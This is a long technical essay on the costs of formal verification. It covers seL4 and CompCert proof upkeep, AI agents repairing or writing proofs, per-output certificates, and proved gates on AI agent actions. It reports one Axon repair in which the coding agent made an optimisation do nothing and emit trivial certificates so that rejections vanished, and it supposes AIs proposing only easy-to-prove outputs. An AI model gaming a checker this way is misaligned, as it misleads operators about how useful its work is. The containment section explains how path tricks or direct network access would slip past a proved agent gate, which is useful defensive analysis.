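The seL4 researchers also searched their records for a way to predict how much work the next proof would take. For each operation that programs can request from the kernel, *Formal Specifications Better Than Function Points for Code Sizing* (Staples, Kolanski and colleagues, 2013) compares the length of the specification with the length of the C code. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) reports correlations above 0.9 between the two. Function points, a standard way of sizing software from its requirements, correlated with the code at only 0.19. In a second study, the work of writing a proof grew roughly linearly with the proof's length.

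The third study compared the size of a lemma's statement, measured by the number of distinct definitions it involves, with the number of lines needed to prove it. In four parts of the seL4 proof and two unrelated Isabelle projects, proof length grew with the square of statement size, so a statement twice as large needed about four times as much proof.

If the square rule held everywhere, it would favour many small proofs over one large one. For example, if a statement with 10 definitions needed 100 lines of proof, one with 1,000 definitions would need a million lines, as much as 10,000 of the small ones. A hospital that wanted fewer than 10,000 answers would then write fewer lines by proving each answer separately.

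That calculation is much less reliable than it looks. The rate of growth differed widely between projects. The fit was also much weaker until the researchers left out definitions that a proof never used, and nobody knows for certain which those are until the proof exists. A later study of about 200 entries in a public archive of Isabelle proofs found a good fit in only about 50, though software verification was well represented among them. Above all, a proof about one output saves effort only if its statement involves few definitions. A claim that one battery command is safe for the grid may involve most of the definitions in the world model, however short the command.

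The square rule also complicates claims that verification effort is falling. *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* compares seL4, at 1.4 person-years of proof per thousand lines, with two functions of a file system written in Cogent, at 0.6. The better language and more modular design probably explain some of the difference. But the two functions total 500 lines, and if effort grows with the square of size, small programs should take less effort per line, a caveat the post includes.

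A few projects like these can show that experts are able to prove programs of around 10,000 lines, and roughly how much work it took them. They aren't enough to estimate the average effort, partly because they leave out failed projects. Klein and colleagues mention some failures in their 2014 paper. In the 1970s, a team at UCLA spent 5 person-years on a secure version of Unix and finished 90 percent of the specification but only 20 percent of the proofs about the code. A German project set out to prove Microsoft's Hyper-V correct but eventually demonstrated its techniques on a small, idealised substitute. An organisation starting its first large proof could also fall short, and the effort per finished line doesn't account for that risk.

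### What triggers a new proof

The seL4 team first finished its proof in July 2009 and has worked on it ever since. Gerwin Klein (2015) explained why on the project's mailing list. Most changes to the kernel were new features (such as better real-time support), simplifications or performance improvements. The team also changed the proofs alone, to prove new properties or make later maintenance easier. The verified code no longer needed changes to fix programming errors, a common reason for changing software.

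The seL4 proofs grew from 200,000 lines in 2009 to 480,000 by the 2014 paper and about 500,000 in 2015. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* puts them at over 600,000, including proofs about software that runs on top of the kernel. The C code stayed at around 10,000 lines, so most of the growth came from new proofs rather than repairs to old ones. For example, the team proved that the kernel keeps programs from reading or altering one another's data without permission, and that the compiled code matches the C.

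By 2014, proofs added to seL4 after the original one had taken 8.5 person-years, more than a third of the effort spent on the original. They made the kernel more valuable but also gave the team more proofs to maintain. To prove confidentiality, the researchers had to make the abstract specification deterministic and then repair the existing correctness proofs. They did this because they wanted a stronger theorem, not because users wanted a different kernel. The work took 18.5 person-months, one of the few maintenance figures based on weekly records.

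CompCert's news page lists about forty releases between March 2008 and February 2026. Version 1.12.1 is functionally identical to 1.12 and was released only to make the proofs work with a newer version of Coq. Many other releases combine new features with similar adjustments. The page doesn't give the hours spent on any of this work, so the figure of 4 person-years describes the effort behind CompCert as of 2011, not the current compiler.

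CompCert has also required continuing work beyond proof upkeep. In March 2026, 18 years after its first public release, it helped an aircraft computer gain certification. This was the first time that the use of a compiler had earned certification credit for critical avionics software. The project describes the qualification as a huge effort.

### What one change costs

Klein and colleagues say in the 2014 paper that they cannot give a general price for a change, but they do describe particular cases.

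| Change to seL4 | Work on the proofs |
|---|---|
| Small local optimisation, about a day to write | 2–3 days |
| New system call that bundles existing ones, one day to write | Less than a quarter of a person-month |
| Hand-optimised fast route for messages between programs | 5 person-months |
| New scheduling method | 9 person-months |
| Reply capabilities, under 5 percent of the code | About 1 person-year |
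| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | 1.5–2 person-years |

The change that needed the most proof work took more than a hundred times as much as the one that needed the least. The cost formula uses a single value, U, for the upkeep after each change, which is fine for an average but doesn't help predict how much work the next change will need. Even a small code change can need a lot of proof work. Adding reply capabilities, which are single-use permissions that let one program answer another's request, took little code. But the kernel creates and deletes them in the middle of sending a message, and the existing proof relied on such operations happening only under carefully controlled conditions. Some of the properties the team had proved were no longer true, and the repair took 17 percent of the original proof effort.

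The two largest changes in the table were made before the first proof was complete, so they may overstate how much re-proof work a mature kernel needs. In 2015, Klein called predicting that work "a bit of a black art", but he wrote that changes which invalidate much of the proof had been rare, partly because the team tried to pick changes that suited the kernel's design.

After every change, a computer reruns all the proofs and reports which ones failed. Potts and colleagues contrast this with conventional certification, where every change requires an expensive informal review. But people still have to repair the failed proofs, which can discourage improvements. In 2014, the verified route for messages took 227 processor cycles, while the team's best unverified version took 188. There was no fundamental obstacle to proving the faster version, but the team didn't think every small gain justified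 another proof.

### Upkeep with AI

All the figures so far are for human labour. Three publications from 2026 test AI on upkeep or something close to it.

Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, tested whether proofs survive edits that leave a program's behaviour unchanged. Suppose a programmer moves the body of Max into a new function called pick, so that Max only calls pick. Max still returns the same answers, but a Lean proof may fail if it replaces Max with its definition and then depends on the comparison of a and b appearing there, because the definition now contains only a call to pick.

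Their benchmark, RefactorProof, applies five kinds of edit to 185 small programs. It keeps only the 458 edited versions that Lean can prove equivalent to the originals, then runs the old proof unchanged on the new program. Wrapping the whole body in a temporary variable never broke a proof, but moving code into a new function, as in the example, usually did. After such edits, an average of 4.3 percent of the human-written proofs still worked, compared with 13 to 27 percent of those written by three AI models specialised in proving.

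Most of the failures were trivial to fix. Adding the new function's name to one step of the proof repaired 51 of 54 eligible human proofs and 58 of 85 eligible AI proofs. The AI proofs broke less often, but this fix worked on a smaller share of the eligible ones. The programs were short and the models small (the best proved only about 16 percent of the original tasks in five attempts), so neither difference can be assumed to hold for kernels or current frontier models.

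The test deliberately ruled out one way around this problem, which is to prove that the edited program always gives the same results as the original. Any theorem about the original's results then holds for the edited program too. Lean found this proof of equivalence automatically for 196 of the 197 edits that moved code into a new function. A maintenance tool could use that proof and leave the old one unchanged, so upkeep on small programs could take almost no work when edits preserve behaviour.

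Concurrent programs, in which several threads share memory, are a harder test. *VerusWeave* (Ribeiro, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) took verified Rust code from four open-source projects and deleted parts of the proofs. An AI agent had 20 minutes to restore the missing parts without changing the program or its specification, and a separate checker looked for cheating. Four agent programs, all using the model GPT-5.6 Luna, completed 75 to 85 percent of 75 tasks, most of which had a single gap. They completed 29 to 47 percent of 17 tasks that removed all the selected proofs from a module at once.

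A module has about four gaps on average, and an agent that closes each with a probability of 80 percent, independently, will close all four about 41 percent of the time. This can largely explain the results without Ribeiro and colleagues' suggestion that coordinating several repairs is harder than making one. Under either explanation, the difficulty of closing every gap matters for upkeep, because a change that breaks many lemmas leaves the program unproved until all of them are repaired. The benchmark leaves out the hardest part of the reply-capabilities repair. The proofs missing from the benchmark are all known to exist, since the code and the specification haven't changed.

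*AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (Wang, 2026) describes a proof that could not be restored because its central assumption had become false. CertiGC is a verified garbage collector, a program that reclaims memory no longer in use. It saves time by collecting recently created objects separately from older ones. The original proof assumed that older objects never point to younger ones. That was true as long as programs couldn't modify objects after creating them, but a new version of the collector allowed such modifications.

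Wang repaired the proof with OpenAI's coding agent Codex between 22 April and 3 May 2026. The new version keeps a list of pointers from older to younger objects. Codex proposed the replacement assumption that every such pointer is on the list. Wang judged this the right condition and told Codex not to change definitions without discussion. The work took 59.3 hours of active agent time, 13,305 tool calls and 415 human prompts, about one prompt for every nine minutes of agent time.

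The proof assistant accepted the main theorem on 29 April. Two days later, an audit found that the specification of the C code still contained the old assumption, so the guarantee for that code excluded exactly the programs that the new version was meant to support. No proof checker could have flagged this error, because every proof was valid. Finding it required someone to compare the theorem with the collector's intended purpose.

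The twelve days spent on the CertiGC change look very short beside the person-year that the seL4 team spent on reply capabilities, a change that also invalidated parts of an existing proof. This isn't a measured speed-up, because people had been preparing the CertiGC change since November 2024 and there was no comparison group. Even so, Codex did much of the tedious work of carrying a new condition through thousands of lines of proof, though it still needed human attention, with a prompt every nine minutes.

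### Paying per change, paying per output

These "one-time" proofs therefore need more work whenever the owners of seL4 and CompCert change the program, the specification, the supported hardware or the proof assistant, but not each time someone uses the program. CompCert has had about forty releases in 18 years, and no compilation run with them needed its own proof. Proving every command from the controller that issues one a second would require about forty proofs in under a minute.

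The seL4 team can also choose when to verify new features. In his 2015 message, Klein mentions that experimental features wait on a separate branch until they are suitable for verification, and that requests for new verified features have to come with funding. A grid operator can't postpone responding to a rise in demand in this way.

How much this matters depends on the number of outputs. Reply capabilities were among the most expensive changes in seL4's record, and repairing the proofs cost about $139,000 at 2014 labour prices. At the invented price of $2 for each proved command, the same money would pay for proofs of the battery fleet's commands for 35 minutes, or of the hospital's treatment plans for almost seven years.

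## Built systems that check a certificate for each output

The $2 price for each proved battery command is invented, like the other prices. But systems that require a proof or certificate with each output have existed since the 1990s, mostly in compilers and related tools, and their builders measured the overhead. Checking a proof or certificate often takes a few milliseconds.

### Proof-carrying code

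Proof-carrying code, which Avni and colleagues later extended to AI answers, began as a way to run untrusted code safely inside an operating system's kernel. Network monitoring programs use packet filters, small routines that select which arriving packets the program receives. A filter runs fastest inside the kernel, but a faulty or malicious one could do great damage there. The standard method was therefore to interpret the filter one instruction at a time and check each memory access. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, replaced those checks with a proof that the filter is safe.

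The kernel's designer first publishes a safety policy. A filter may read only the packet and a small scratch area, may write only to the scratch area, and may jump only forwards, so that it always finishes. The filter's author then runs a tool that goes through the machine code and combines every condition that must hold for the code to obey the policy into one logical statement. The author uses a theorem prover to prove the statement, then sends the code and the proof to the kernel. The kernel recomputes the statement from the code it received and checks that the proof establishes it. If it does, the filter runs from then on without any checks.

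One example is a program of seven instructions that may change a data word only if the tag beside it is not zero. In that case, it adds one to the word. The proof must show that both words are readable and that the data word is writable whenever the tag is not zero. The kernel guarantees exactly this when it calls the program, so the proof is short, and checking it took 1.4 milliseconds. If the instruction that tests the tag were removed, the proof would have to show that the data word is writable in every case. The old proof doesn't show this, so the kernel would reject the program.

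The checker is about five pages of C. Necula and Lee tried it on four filters written by hand in assembly language.

| Packets the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Checking time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Internet packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| Those from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| Those between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| Those for one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

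A prover that Necula and Lee call a toy took 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof when it needed no help. The search therefore took thousands of times as long as the check, far more than the factor of 48 in the battery example.

The filter for one port ran faster than the standard interpreted filter, and after 1,200 packets the time saved equalled the time spent checking it. On the university network where the test traffic was recorded, 1,200 packets arrived in about a second. This calculation leaves out the search, which the filter's author runs. At the same saving per packet, making up for 5 to 10 seconds of search would take between 3.5 and 7 million packets, or one to two hours of traffic, which is still very little for a filter that runs for months.

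Proof-carrying code is practical here because each proof covers a program that then makes a thousand decisions a second, so R in the cost formula is very large. Proving each packet's decision separately would make no sense, since a proved filter decides in less than half a microsecond and checking a proof takes at least a thousand times longer. Proof-carrying code is therefore a good precedent for an AI system that delivers programs, but not for one that delivers commands.

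The proofs were also easy. None of the four filters contains a loop. When Necula and Lee tried a short routine with a loop, they had to write the invariant by hand, and they name this as the main obstacle to automatic proof. If a proof is difficult, the programmer can add run-time checks to the code, which make the proof easier but the program slower. The policy covers only safety, so a filter that throws away every packet would pass.

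Compilers can supply such proofs more easily than human authors can. *Oracle-Based Checking of Untrusted Software* (Necula, 2001) reported that one of the major uses of the method was a Java compiler that produced a proof of type safety along with the machine code. Type safety means, for example, that a program never treats an ordinary number as a memory address. Java's rules already guarantee type safety for the source program, so the compiler only has to show that its translation preserves it.

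### Checking each compilation instead of the compiler

A type-safe program can still be a wrong translation. CompCert rules out wrong translations with one theorem that covers every program it compiles. Translation validation leaves the compiler unproved and instead checks each compilation by comparing the program before and after. Necula (2000), in *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler*, did this for gcc, a widely used C compiler that was not designed to be proved correct.

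Suppose a program fills a table in which entry number i is g × i + 3. To avoid the multiplication, which used to be slow, an optimising compiler uses a running value r that starts at 3 and grows by g at each step. To confirm that the two versions agree, the validator needs the relation r = g × i + 3. The relation holds at the start, where i is 0 and r is 3. If it holds at one step, r becomes g × i + 3 + g at the next, which equals g × (i + 1) + 3, so it holds there too. The two versions therefore store the same numbers, however long the table is. The compiler could have output this relation as a certificate, but gcc didn't, so Necula's validator had to infer it by comparing the two versions.

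The validator is about 10,500 lines of code, roughly the size of one of gcc's own passes (the stages in which it transforms a program). Necula ran it while compiling the Linux kernel and gcc itself, which has 5,909 functions. For gcc, checking each of five passes took between 7 and 17 minutes. On average, checking a pass took about four times as long as running it.

The validator also failed fairly often. Depending on the pass, it could not settle 0.01 to 3.5 percent of the conditions it had to check. A typical pass over gcc produced 1.6 million conditions, so a 3.5 percent failure rate would leave 56,000 unsettled. For some optimisations, the validator raised false alarms on about one function in ten, failing to confirm translations that were correct. Necula wanted a tool for testing compilers, so somebody had to investigate each alarm. On two programs known to trigger bugs in an older version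 of gcc, the validator flagged the errors, but it also raised three false alarms on one of them, a program of only 100 lines.

Translation validation has kept finding errors since then. *GCC Translation Validation* (2022) describes a simple validator that found a few more bugs in gcc when run on the compiler's own test programs.

The seL4 proof originally assumed that the C compiler was correct. In 2013, Sewell, Myreen and Klein removed that assumption by using translation validation to connect the compiled kernel to its C code. The best-known one-time proof therefore now includes a part that must be repeated for each compilation. This adds little work per use, because a compiled kernel can run on any number of devices. It also shows that a system can combine a one-time proof with checks of individual outputs.

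### Axon

Axon, a 2026 compiler, was designed around that mixture. In *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean*, Rinard (2026) reports that the coding agent Claude Code wrote all of Axon's code and proofs in 34 days under his supervision. He did not read the proved code. The source language is small and modelled on Fortran, with no procedures and only one-dimensional arrays, so the project is much less ambitious than CompCert.

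Axon's first step breaks the source program into simple instructions, and its last step turns simple instructions into assembly code. Claude Code proved both steps correct once, for all programs. The optimisation passes between them have no such proof. Instead, each pass produces a new version of the program and a certificate, and a checker tests whether the certificate shows that the new version behaves like the old one. If the checker rejects the certificate, Axon keeps the old version. The checker has been proved correct, with about 1,000 lines of code and over 4,500 lines of proof.

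A certificate matches each instruction in the optimised program with a place in the original. It lists equations between the variables of the two versions, like the relation between r and i above. For each step of the optimised program, it also gives the path the original would take. The checker tests 31 conditions. Among other things, the optimised program must not divide by zero or read outside an array where the original would not have.

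Axon could safely use an early version of one pass even though it was wrong for some loops. The pass moves assignments of constants out of loops, and this version assumed that a variable set to a constant in a loop has that value throughout. This is true if the loop sets x to 1 and never changes it, but false if the loop later sets x to 2. The checker accepted the certificates for loops of the first kind and rejected the others. No one could have proved this version correct for all loops.

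When the checker rejects an optimisation, the compiled program runs slower but is still correct. Axon's optimisations made 24 standard numerical benchmarks run more than five times as fast on average, so the user would lose that speedup if the checker rejected all of them.

### Certificates against full proofs

Rinard had Claude Code build three optimisations twice, once with certificates and once with a full proof in advance. *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development* (Rinard, 2026) reports the effort each version took.

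| Optimisation | Agent's active time, certificates | Agent's active time, full proof | Tokens, full proof ÷ certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing unreachable code | 18 minutes | 5 h 58 min | 25 |
| The same, plus removing unused assignments | 1 h 5 min | 8 h 11 min | 8.8 |
| Replacing variables with known constants | 1 h 10 min | 9 h 40 min | 10.2 |

These ratios exclude all work on the checker. Including the work of extending it for these optimisations lowers them to between 3.5 and 4.3, which still excludes the work of building the original checker. The ratios come from one agent under one supervisor, and the certificate version was always done first. Still, the direction is as expected, since each certificate concerns only one program.

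Certificates have to be checked at every compilation. For the third optimisation on the largest benchmark, the pass took 25 milliseconds, writing the certificate took 4, and checking it took 401. The fully proved version needs no check, but it took 4,127 milliseconds, nearly ten times the certificate version's total. Rinard attributes this to the agent's choice of slower algorithms that were easier to prove. On the smallest benchmarks the proved version was faster, taking well under a millisecond, while the certificate version took almost two.

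Across the 24 benchmarks, checking a certificate for this optimisation took between 80 and 113 times as long as writing it. In the theory and for the packet filters, by contrast, finding a proof is much harder than checking it. The optimiser writes down facts it has already computed instead of searching for a proof, and the checker then has to go through the whole program to confirm them.

Axon took between 0.4 and 103 seconds to compile with all the optimisations, compared with about a tenth of a second for a conventional Fortran compiler. Certificates account for only part of the difference. Rinard found that checking took about 90 percent or more of the time for the lighter optimisations but less than 2 percent for register allocation, the most complex one.

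### Rejections and repairs

The 24 benchmarks had guided Axon's development, so good results on them were expected. In *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (Rinard, 2026), an automated system generated random programs, recorded every rejected certificate, and gave the records to a coding agent to make repairs. At first, most of the random programs led to a rejection or exposed a defect.

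Over three rounds of testing with about 14,000 programs, the system found 28 distinct combinations of an optimisation and a failed condition. The agent removed all of them with 14 repairs. The last 3,758 programs, which came from a different generator, produced no rejections.

As Rinard describes them, only one of the 14 causes of rejection was an optimisation that would have produced a wrong program. The register allocator had put two values in the same register while the program still needed one of them. In the other 13 cases, the optimisation was sound, but its certificate was faulty or the checker was too strict.

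Six of the repairs changed an optimisation or the code that writes its certificates, and eight changed the checker. The checker repairs cost more because any change to the checker requires a repair to its correctness proof. At Anthropic's list prices for Claude Opus 4.8, the successful sessions cost $5.21 on average for the six and $14.66 for the eight, or about $150 for all 14. Each took between 19 and 79 minutes. In the cost formula, a small addition to G raised p from a low value to nearly 1, which is well worth it when every later compilation benefits.

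A high acceptance rate p can make a system look more useful than it is. In one repair, the agent left the checker unchanged. Instead, it made the optimisation do nothing in the difficult cases and issue a trivial certificate. The rejections disappeared, but the programs ran no faster than before. An AI system that learned to propose only what is easy to prove would also have a high acceptance rate, and an operator would notice the problem only by checking how useful its outputs were.

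The checker also can't catch errors in the description of the machine, on which all of Axon's proofs depend. Rinard's system tested this description by running random sequences of instructions both on the real processor and in the formal model. In the first half hour, 82 percent of 8,200 sequences exposed a defect. For example, the model ranked negative floating-point numbers in reverse order, and the unproved program that prints the assembly code sometimes named the wrong register. The sequences were artificial, so this doesn't mean that Axon compiles 82 percent of real programs wrongly. Five repairs fixed every defect the tests had found, at a cost of $19.19. Rinard could test a processor thousands of times in half an hour, but nobody can do that with patients.

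### Why these certificates are cheap

An optimiser bases each change on a fact about the program. For example, it deletes an assignment because no later instruction reads the variable, and that fact is most of the certificate. A neural network that proposes a treatment plan has no such list of facts to supply. It can produce an explanation in words, but a person or a program still has to turn that into a proof, which brings back the cost of search, s. Necula's work on gcc suggests what happens when the producer gives no reasons and the checker has to reconstruct them. His checker mostly succeeded, but only because he knew which kinds of change gcc makes.

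Axon uses no AI when it compiles a program, so its speed is not evidence that an AI system can certify its outputs in milliseconds. Claude Code wrote the certificate generators beforehand, and spent most of its working time searching for the one-time proofs. A grid company could do the same by having an AI write a conventional program that issues battery commands with certificates. Each command would take little computation, but the company would be relying on the conventional program rather than the AI's judgement in each case.

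These systems also check the same property every time. For a compiler, the old program serves as the specification of the new one, so nobody has to write a specification for each compilation. The packet filters all share one policy about memory. The batteries' safe range is just as simple, and so are many limits on what an AI agent may do, such as a cap on payments. But a treatment plan has no earlier, correct version to compare it with, and "safe for this patient" is not yet a formal statement.

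The fixed property that a system checks can also be the wrong one. Cryptographic proofs, for example, show only that a neural network's computation ran correctly. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* collects reported times for producing them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving how it processed a prompt took 0.39 seconds per token. For GPT-2, a very small model from 2019, proving generated text took about 0.30 seconds per token in one system. The company Attestable reports 0.019 seconds per token for a model with 31 billion parameters on a single H100 chip. The hardware and security levels differ, so these times don't show a trend. Proving a 500-token plan would take two and a half minutes at the GPT-2 rate and about 9.5 seconds at Attestable's. Proving one step of fine-tuning takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself, which is at the upper end of the slowdowns already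 given for inference. A hospital could use such a proof to check that its supplier had not substituted a cheaper model, but the proof would still be valid if the approved model recommended a lethal dose.

Finally, these systems can reject an output without doing much harm. Axon can always use the unoptimised program, an operating system that rejects a packet filter can go back to interpreting it, and a battery can usually sit idle for a minute. But doing nothing may be dangerous when a power line is about to overload, and a patient still needs treatment after a hospital rejects a treatment plan. Necula's false alarm rate of one function in ten would be a minor nuisance in Axon but a serious problem in a hospital, where each rejection takes up a doctor's time.

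Of the AI outputs considered so far, translating an old C program into Rust comes closest to what a compiler does. The C program is the specification, the AI can record how parts of the new program correspond to parts of the old, and the owner will use the result for years. If the certificate fails, the owner can keep running the C program, but this is a weaker fallback than Axon's because the C program's memory errors are the reason for translating it.

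## Built systems with a gate proved once for all outputs

Axon still needed a certificate for every optimisation, even though Claude Code had proved its checker correct once. Many rules about AI actions can be enforced without certificates, because a gate proved correct once can test each action directly, as the battery company's does. This design weakens the contrast between seL4 and guaranteed-safe AI more than any other design does, because no output needs its own proof, even if every output is different. Several teams have built systems with such gates, although some of them proved less than a customer might assume.

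### Every action an AI could send

An AI agent acts through a framework, ordinary software that reads the files and calls the tools specified in the model's output. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) proved a safety policy for PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines. The policy lets an agent read only files in its workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps.

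They wrote the proof in Dafny, where the AI appears as a method with no body that returns an action. Dafny has no information about how this method chooses, so the proof must cover every action in the permitted format, just as the proof of Max covers every pair of whole numbers. The framework refuses any request for a file outside the workspace, whether it came from a confused model, a malicious one or a random number generator. The seL4 team treated the programs that run on their kernel the same way.

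The theorem has two premises. The first is that an abstract model of the framework satisfies the policy for every possible sequence of actions. The second is that the abstract model can match each step of a more detailed model with the same action, and that the detailed step satisfies the policy whenever the abstract one does. Applied step by step, these premises imply that the detailed model always satisfies the policy, whichever AI supplies the actions. Dafny checked both premises and compiled the verified source into the Python code that runs.

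The guarantee holds for the running system only if everything the agent can do to the outside world goes through the framework. A direct network connection would break this assumption, and a bug in Python or the operating system could too. The theorem also doesn't cover whether the agent's words are true, deceptive or manipulative, because the framework receives only the action's type and arguments. If the approved list includes a tool that runs arbitrary commands, the list restricts very little.

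Even the rule about files may be weaker than it sounds. In the published theorem, a path is "in the workspace" if it starts with the name of the workspace folder. The path /workspace/../passwords.txt starts that way, but the two dots lead back out of the folder. Unless other code resolves such paths first, reading that file would satisfy the theorem.

A pipeline of Claude models did most of the proof work, writing the specifications and proofs in four runs on two example agents. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens. At an assumed $25 per million tokens, the largest run would cost $85. After that, checking each action takes little more than comparing strings and reading a counter.

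One of these proofs was partly empty. The second agent was supposed to read only documents on an approved list, but the specification template had fields only for files, tools and steps. When the AI writing the specification could not see the agent's code, it treated each document as a tool call, so the rule about approved tools also covered documents. When it could see the code, it left the tool field unused because documents had no field of their own. "Every tool call is on the approved list" was then true because the model recorded no tool calls. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed three automatic quality tests, although it did not restrict which documents the agent could read.

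### Cedar

A company that changes its rules every week would not want to prove a new gate each time. Amazon's policy language Cedar avoids this by separating the rules from the engine that applies them. In Cedar, the battery company's rules might look like this, with charge in kilowatt-hours:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"ChangeCharge", resource)
when {
  resource.charge + context.change >= 10000 &&
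  resource.charge + context.change <= 90000
};

forbid (principal, action, resource)
when { resource.underRepair };
```

The engine allows a request only if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does. If the manufacturer narrows the safe range, the company edits two numbers, and everything proved about the engine still holds.

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1,673-line model of the engine, written in Lean, with 5,714 lines of proof. The team proved, among other things, that the engine denies any request that no rule permits, that a "forbid" always overrides a "permit", and that the order of the rules makes no difference.

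Customers run a different program, about 15,700 lines of Rust, and the team has tested but not proved that it agrees with the model. Every day, the team runs both versions on millions of randomly generated rules and requests and checks for disagreements. The proof work exposed four bugs, and the testing exposed another 21. Ten of those 21 were differences between the Rust code and the Lean model. The parser, which reads the rules, has no Lean model. The team considered proving the Rust code directly but judged that the available tools couldn't yet handle enough of the language. An error in a production decision is therefore unlikely, but the proofs don't rule it out.

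During testing, the Rust engine took a median of 10 microseconds per decision. In *Cedar* (2024), the median was 4 to 5 microseconds for a file-sharing application and about 11 for a code-hosting one, not counting the time to load data or send the request over a network. At 10 microseconds each, checking the battery fleet's billion commands a year would take less than three hours of processor time.

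Amazon's cloud division, AWS, also sells Cedar as a gate for AI agents. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a gateway between the agent and its tools that blocks every call unless a rule permits it. In one example, an agent may give a bulk discount only to platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The agent can't alter the customer's status, which comes from a login token, but it supplies the quantity itself. If the customer ordered 6 items and the agent enters 60, the request satisfies the rule. To prevent this, the discount tool would have to look up the order itself.

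Administrators can describe a rule in plain English and have a language model write the Cedar version. AWS then converts the rules into formulas and looks for logical mistakes, such as a rule that never applies because it requires a customer to be both gold and platinum. This analysis can't detect that the model wrote $5,000 where the administrator meant $500, because both rules are logically consistent.

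### Amazon's checks on written answers

Cedar can check a refund request because the request has a field for the amount, but a chatbot's answer about refunds is a paragraph of English with no such field. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, part of its Bedrock AI service, are designed to apply logic to such answers. An, Bayless and colleagues explain the method in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*.

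Once per policy, a language model translates a company's policy document into logical rules, which people can inspect and correct. For each answer, three language models separately translate the question and answer into the same vocabulary, and a solver compares the translations. If all three agree, the solver tests whether the answer follows from the rules. Otherwise, the service returns "ambiguous" with two conflicting translations instead of a verdict.

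In one example, a park charges $37.50 for admission in the low season. Seniors get 40 percent off but pay a $10 processing fee, and 10 percent tax is added to the total. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough, and the chatbot says no. The answer depends on whether the senior buys credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar of admission. Without credits, the total is $35.75. Using credits cuts the discount to 25 percent, but with $15 of credits the total still falls to just under $35.34. The solver found both cases and reported that the chatbot's answer didn't follow from the rules. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the answer.

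The solver's step is as reliable as any proof, but the translation step is unproved. Proving a translation correct would require a formal statement of what the English means, which is what the models are already trying to produce. Sometimes the English is ambiguous. For example, an airline policy that An and colleagues studied says passengers may get a refund after a five-hour delay but does not make clear whether those who flew anyway qualify.

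Agreement between translations is evidence that they are faithful, but three models can misread a sentence in the same way. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate the logic back into English and then into logic again, and likewise treat a match as evidence of a faithful translation. *FOL-Proof* (2026) derives the permissible readings of a sentence from fixed linguistic rules, so the verdict doesn't depend on a language model, but users have to trust the rules.

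Amazon's headline accuracy figure of over 99 percent refers to "soundness", which An and colleagues measure as the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals. In 1,689 decisions, the service approved 169 correct answers and 10 that it should not have approved, so its soundness was 99.4 percent. A service that approved nothing would score 100 percent. Of the approved answers, 94.4 percent were correct, so about one approval in 18 was wrong. The service also approved only 14.9 percent of the correct answers. *Prove It, Part 2* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026), an AWS article for startups, states that over 99 percent of approvals were correct, but the counts in the methods paper don't support this.

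On the same test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simply asked to judge the answers with extended thinking, approved 55 percent of the correct ones, and 92.7 percent of its approvals were right. It approved 49 wrong answers and the service approved 10, mostly because Claude approved far more answers overall. An approval from the service was therefore only slightly more likely to be right. The test used rules that nobody had corrected by hand. After people spent several hours working on the airline's rules, the service approved 20 of 44 correct answers and no wrong ones in a small test. Before that work, it had approved 11 correct answers and 2 wrong ones.

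The checks cost very little. Buliani and colleagues give a price of $0.17 per 1,000 units of 1,000 characters each, so checking 100,000 800-character answers a month would cost $13.60. They compare this with $80,000 for human reviewers, at 80 cents per answer, but leave out the answers the service doesn't approve. At the approval rate in the test, about 89,400 of the 100,000 would still need to be handled another way, and sending them all to the reviewers would cost about $71,500.

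A chatbot can reduce that number by revising its answers in response to the solver's feedback. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9 to 46 percent, as measured by the service. At 46 percent, the reviewers' bill would be $43,200. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average. The service only reports its findings, so it becomes a gate only if the customer's software holds back the answers that fail.

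### Checking that a safe way out remains

Vehicles are harder to check than batteries because they have momentum, so a car can be undamaged but already unable to avoid a crash. Engineers have long handled this with the Simplex architecture, in which an unverified controller drives until a monitor switches to a simpler backup. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the classical design as requiring a verified backup controller, which means it needs the same kind of one-time proof as the backup policy in Dalrymple's gatekeeper.

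*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes that requirement. The backup controller can be a neural network and can make mistakes. At each step, the main controller proposes a command, and the backup controller extends it into a plan meant to end somewhere safe, such as parked at the roadside. A decision module simulates the whole plan. If the plan is safe to the end and stays safe afterwards, the module stores it and carries out the first command. Otherwise, it discards the plan and continues with the last one it accepted.

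Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 70 metres from a wall, and needs 40 metres to stop. The AI proposes to hold the car's speed for one second. The car would then be 50 metres from the wall, so the plan "hold for a second, then brake" is safe, and the module accepts it. A second later, the AI proposes the same thing again. That would leave only 30 metres to stop in, so the module rejects the new plan. The car carries out the rest of the old plan by braking, and stops 10 metres from the wall.

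Mehmood and colleagues prove that if the system starts with a safe plan and the module accepts only safe plans, the system stays safe whatever the two controllers do. This is because the module always holds a plan it has already checked. In a simulation of 15 F-16 aircraft crossing a circle, neural networks acting alone caused a collision. With the decision module, the aircraft stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart, above the required 1,500.

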